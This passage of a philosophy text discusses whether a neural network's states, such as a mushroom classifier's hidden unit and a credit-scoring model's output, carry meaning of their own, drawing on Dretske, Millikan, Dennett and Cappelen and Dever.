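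Fred Dretske made a related distinction between functions that people assign to a thing and functions it has independently of their purposes. A doorbell's ring is supposed to indicate that someone has pressed the button, but only because we installed the bell for that. Dretske thought such meaning was tainted by the purposes behind it. He also thought an artifact could in principle acquire meaning of its own by learning, though not when someone first makes it. On that view, a trained mushroom network might have meaning of its own, while a network with the same weights set by hand would have only the meaning we give it.

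A derived proper function is different from derived intentionality, though the two are easy to confuse because both come from something else. An item gets its derived proper function from whatever produced it, which need not be a person or have any thoughts. A chameleon's brown skin, for example, has a derived function without anyone interpreting it. On Millikan's theory, most human beliefs also have derived functions, since they are products of the mechanisms that form beliefs. So if having a derived function made an item's meaning second-hand, most human beliefs would have second-hand meaning too.

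Another comment on the forum post distinguishes original from intrinsic intentionality, which the objection tends to combine. Intentionality is original if no other intentionality brought it about, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. If h2's activity is about mushrooms, its intentionality is not original, because people with thoughts about mushrooms built the network, but it could still be intrinsic. Suppose the park closes, everyone who knew about the network dies, and a solar charger keeps one phone running. On Millikan's theory, h2 is still for cancelling the double count, because its history hasn't changed. An encyclopedia seems different, since the meaning of its words depends on a community of readers.

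Hidden units create another difficulty for the idea that all of a network's meaning is borrowed. The designers can give the output the meaning "poisonous" because they know what the output is for. But they have no thoughts about the hidden unit h2 and may not know it exists, so anyone who thinks a network can only borrow meanings should say that h2's activity means nothing.

### Dennett's reply

Daniel Dennett accepts that the meaning of a machine's states is derived, but argues that the meaning of our own states is too. He imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only in a hibernation capsule. To protect the capsule, you build a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. You can't control the robot while you sleep, so it has to form its own plans, some of which may take a century and some of which may turn out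 badly for you. Dennett says that if you think the robot's plans are about anything only because of your purposes, you should think the same about people. Our genes are related to us roughly as you are to the robot, since natural selection built our bodies as machines that help genes survive. As Allen puts the argument, we can't say what our mental states are about without knowing what they are for in evolutionary terms.

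The obvious objection is that you have purposes to give the robot, but genes have no purposes to give us. Dennett acknowledges that it seems strange for literal meaning to depend on something that has purposes only metaphorically. He replies that natural selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing any reasons. Hearts, for example, spread because they circulate blood, not because of their rhythm. If he is right, a process with no meaning of its own can produce meaning, and the fact that gradient descent does not represent mushrooms would be no objection to h2.

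Dennett also discusses how a device can change its meaning without changing inside. An American drinks machine contains a part that goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Some Panamanian quarter-balboas have the same size, weight and material as US quarters, so the part accepts them too. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. If a company chooses the part for machines in Panama because it can recognise quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Dennett agrees with Millikan that the choice gives the part a new function. If the part arrived in Panama by accident, the first time it accepted a coin there would mean nothing, though people might soon find a use for the part.

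By this reasoning, the lightning phone would get a function as soon as a ranger chose it for flagging mushrooms. Under Roloff's definition it would not, because only products have derived functions and the ranger didn't produce the phone. If the ranger copies the weights onto another phone in order to flag mushrooms, the new weights have a function on both views, because the ranger produced them for that purpose.

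Dennett also thinks that when two interpretations of what natural selection favoured are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about which is right, so the content of our own thoughts can be indeterminate too. We saw something similar with h2, whose history doesn't clearly settle whether it means "red and spotted" or "harmless after all".

Millikan answers the charge of second-hand meaning mainly by denying that there are two kinds of purpose. We tend to think that our own intentions are special because their content seems simply present in our minds. She calls this belief meaning rationalism and says that, as far as she knows, nobody has ever argued for it. Other philosophers had already argued that what we mean by a word can depend on our surroundings, which we can't discover by looking inward, and Millikan sees no reason why it can't depend on history too.

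A network's function is therefore no less real for having come from its designers, since their own purposes came from earlier selection. This won't persuade people who think that intentions are purposeful in a way that hearts are not, but they have to explain the difference without assuming that it is whatever machines lack.

### Content from training labels

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also think meaning depends on things outside the machine, but proper functions play a much smaller part in their theory. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a woman named Lucie a poor credit score, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. She wants to know what makes the number on the screen an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever argue that what a network's output means depends on its relations to people and to the world, so Lucie won't find the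 answer by studying the network's connections. Similarly, a coin is valuable because of how people use it, which she couldn't discover by examining its atoms.

Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and a stranger at the end of the chain can use it to refer to the same person while knowing almost nothing about them. The neural network SmartCredit can't take part in naming something or intend to use a word as others do. But programmers labelled the records of past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk" and trained SmartCredit to match the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training connects its outputs to the property of being high risk.

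Mistakes in the labels make it harder to say what a network's output means. Suppose a programmer labels thousands of borrowers and wrongly marks three of them, A, B and C, as high risk. The output means "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if it stands for whatever the cases with that label have in common, but "high risk" if it stands for what the programmer meant to mark. Cappelen and Dever would choose the account that gives the people who interpret the network the most knowledge. Fictional training cases create a similar problem, because there is no independent fact about whether an invented borrower is high risk.

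Cappelen and Dever appeal to functions only when they ask how SmartCredit can apply the property of being high risk to Lucie. Its output must do more than refer to her and stand for high risk, since a list could do both without attributing high risk to her. They suggest that a state applies a property to a thing because the state's function is to lead to judgments that guide action. That function might come from the designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the network, or from the combined system of people and machine. Cappelen and Dever don't choose among these options, and they say they are showing how such theories could apply to AI, not endorsing any of them.

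On Cappelen and Dever's account, as on Millikan's, a network's past matters. The lightning phone has no labelled examples in its history, so nothing would connect its output to poisonous mushrooms. A student network would be harder to classify. If it learned only from a teacher's answers, its connection to mushrooms would have to run through the teacher, much as our use of "Napoleon" is connected to the man through earlier speakers. The account does not yet settle the case of h2, because Cappelen and Dever concentrate on outputs and leave most questions about internal states for later.

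Cappelen and Dever don't claim to have refuted the view that we are only speaking loosely when we talk of meaning. A sceptic might say that a melanoma detector's output means nothing, and that a doctor simply treats it as evidence, as she would a rash. They reply that good evidence has to be reliable, and that training alone doesn't show what a network reliably responds to. For example, a few pieces of coloured tape can stop a network from recognising a stop sign that any driver would recognise. They suspect that a full theory of when such outputs are good evidence would be very close to a theory of content.

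### Meaning without understanding

Cappelen and Dever ask only whether an output can be about something, setting aside consciousness and whether machines can really think. If SmartCredit's output does mean that Lucie is high risk, they treat it as a further question whether SmartCredit understands credit, or needs any grasp of money and borrowing to do so. They also leave open whether a system could have a single thought without having a range of others.

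Searle's whole objection is that computers lack understanding, though Allen finds Searle's notion of understanding not entirely clear. Dretske similarly complained that computers have no access to the meanings of the symbols they manipulate. Dennett thinks this complaint confuses meaning with knowledge of meaning, since a state can mean something to an organism that cannot know what it means. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for food, but it surely doesn't know that this is the purpose.
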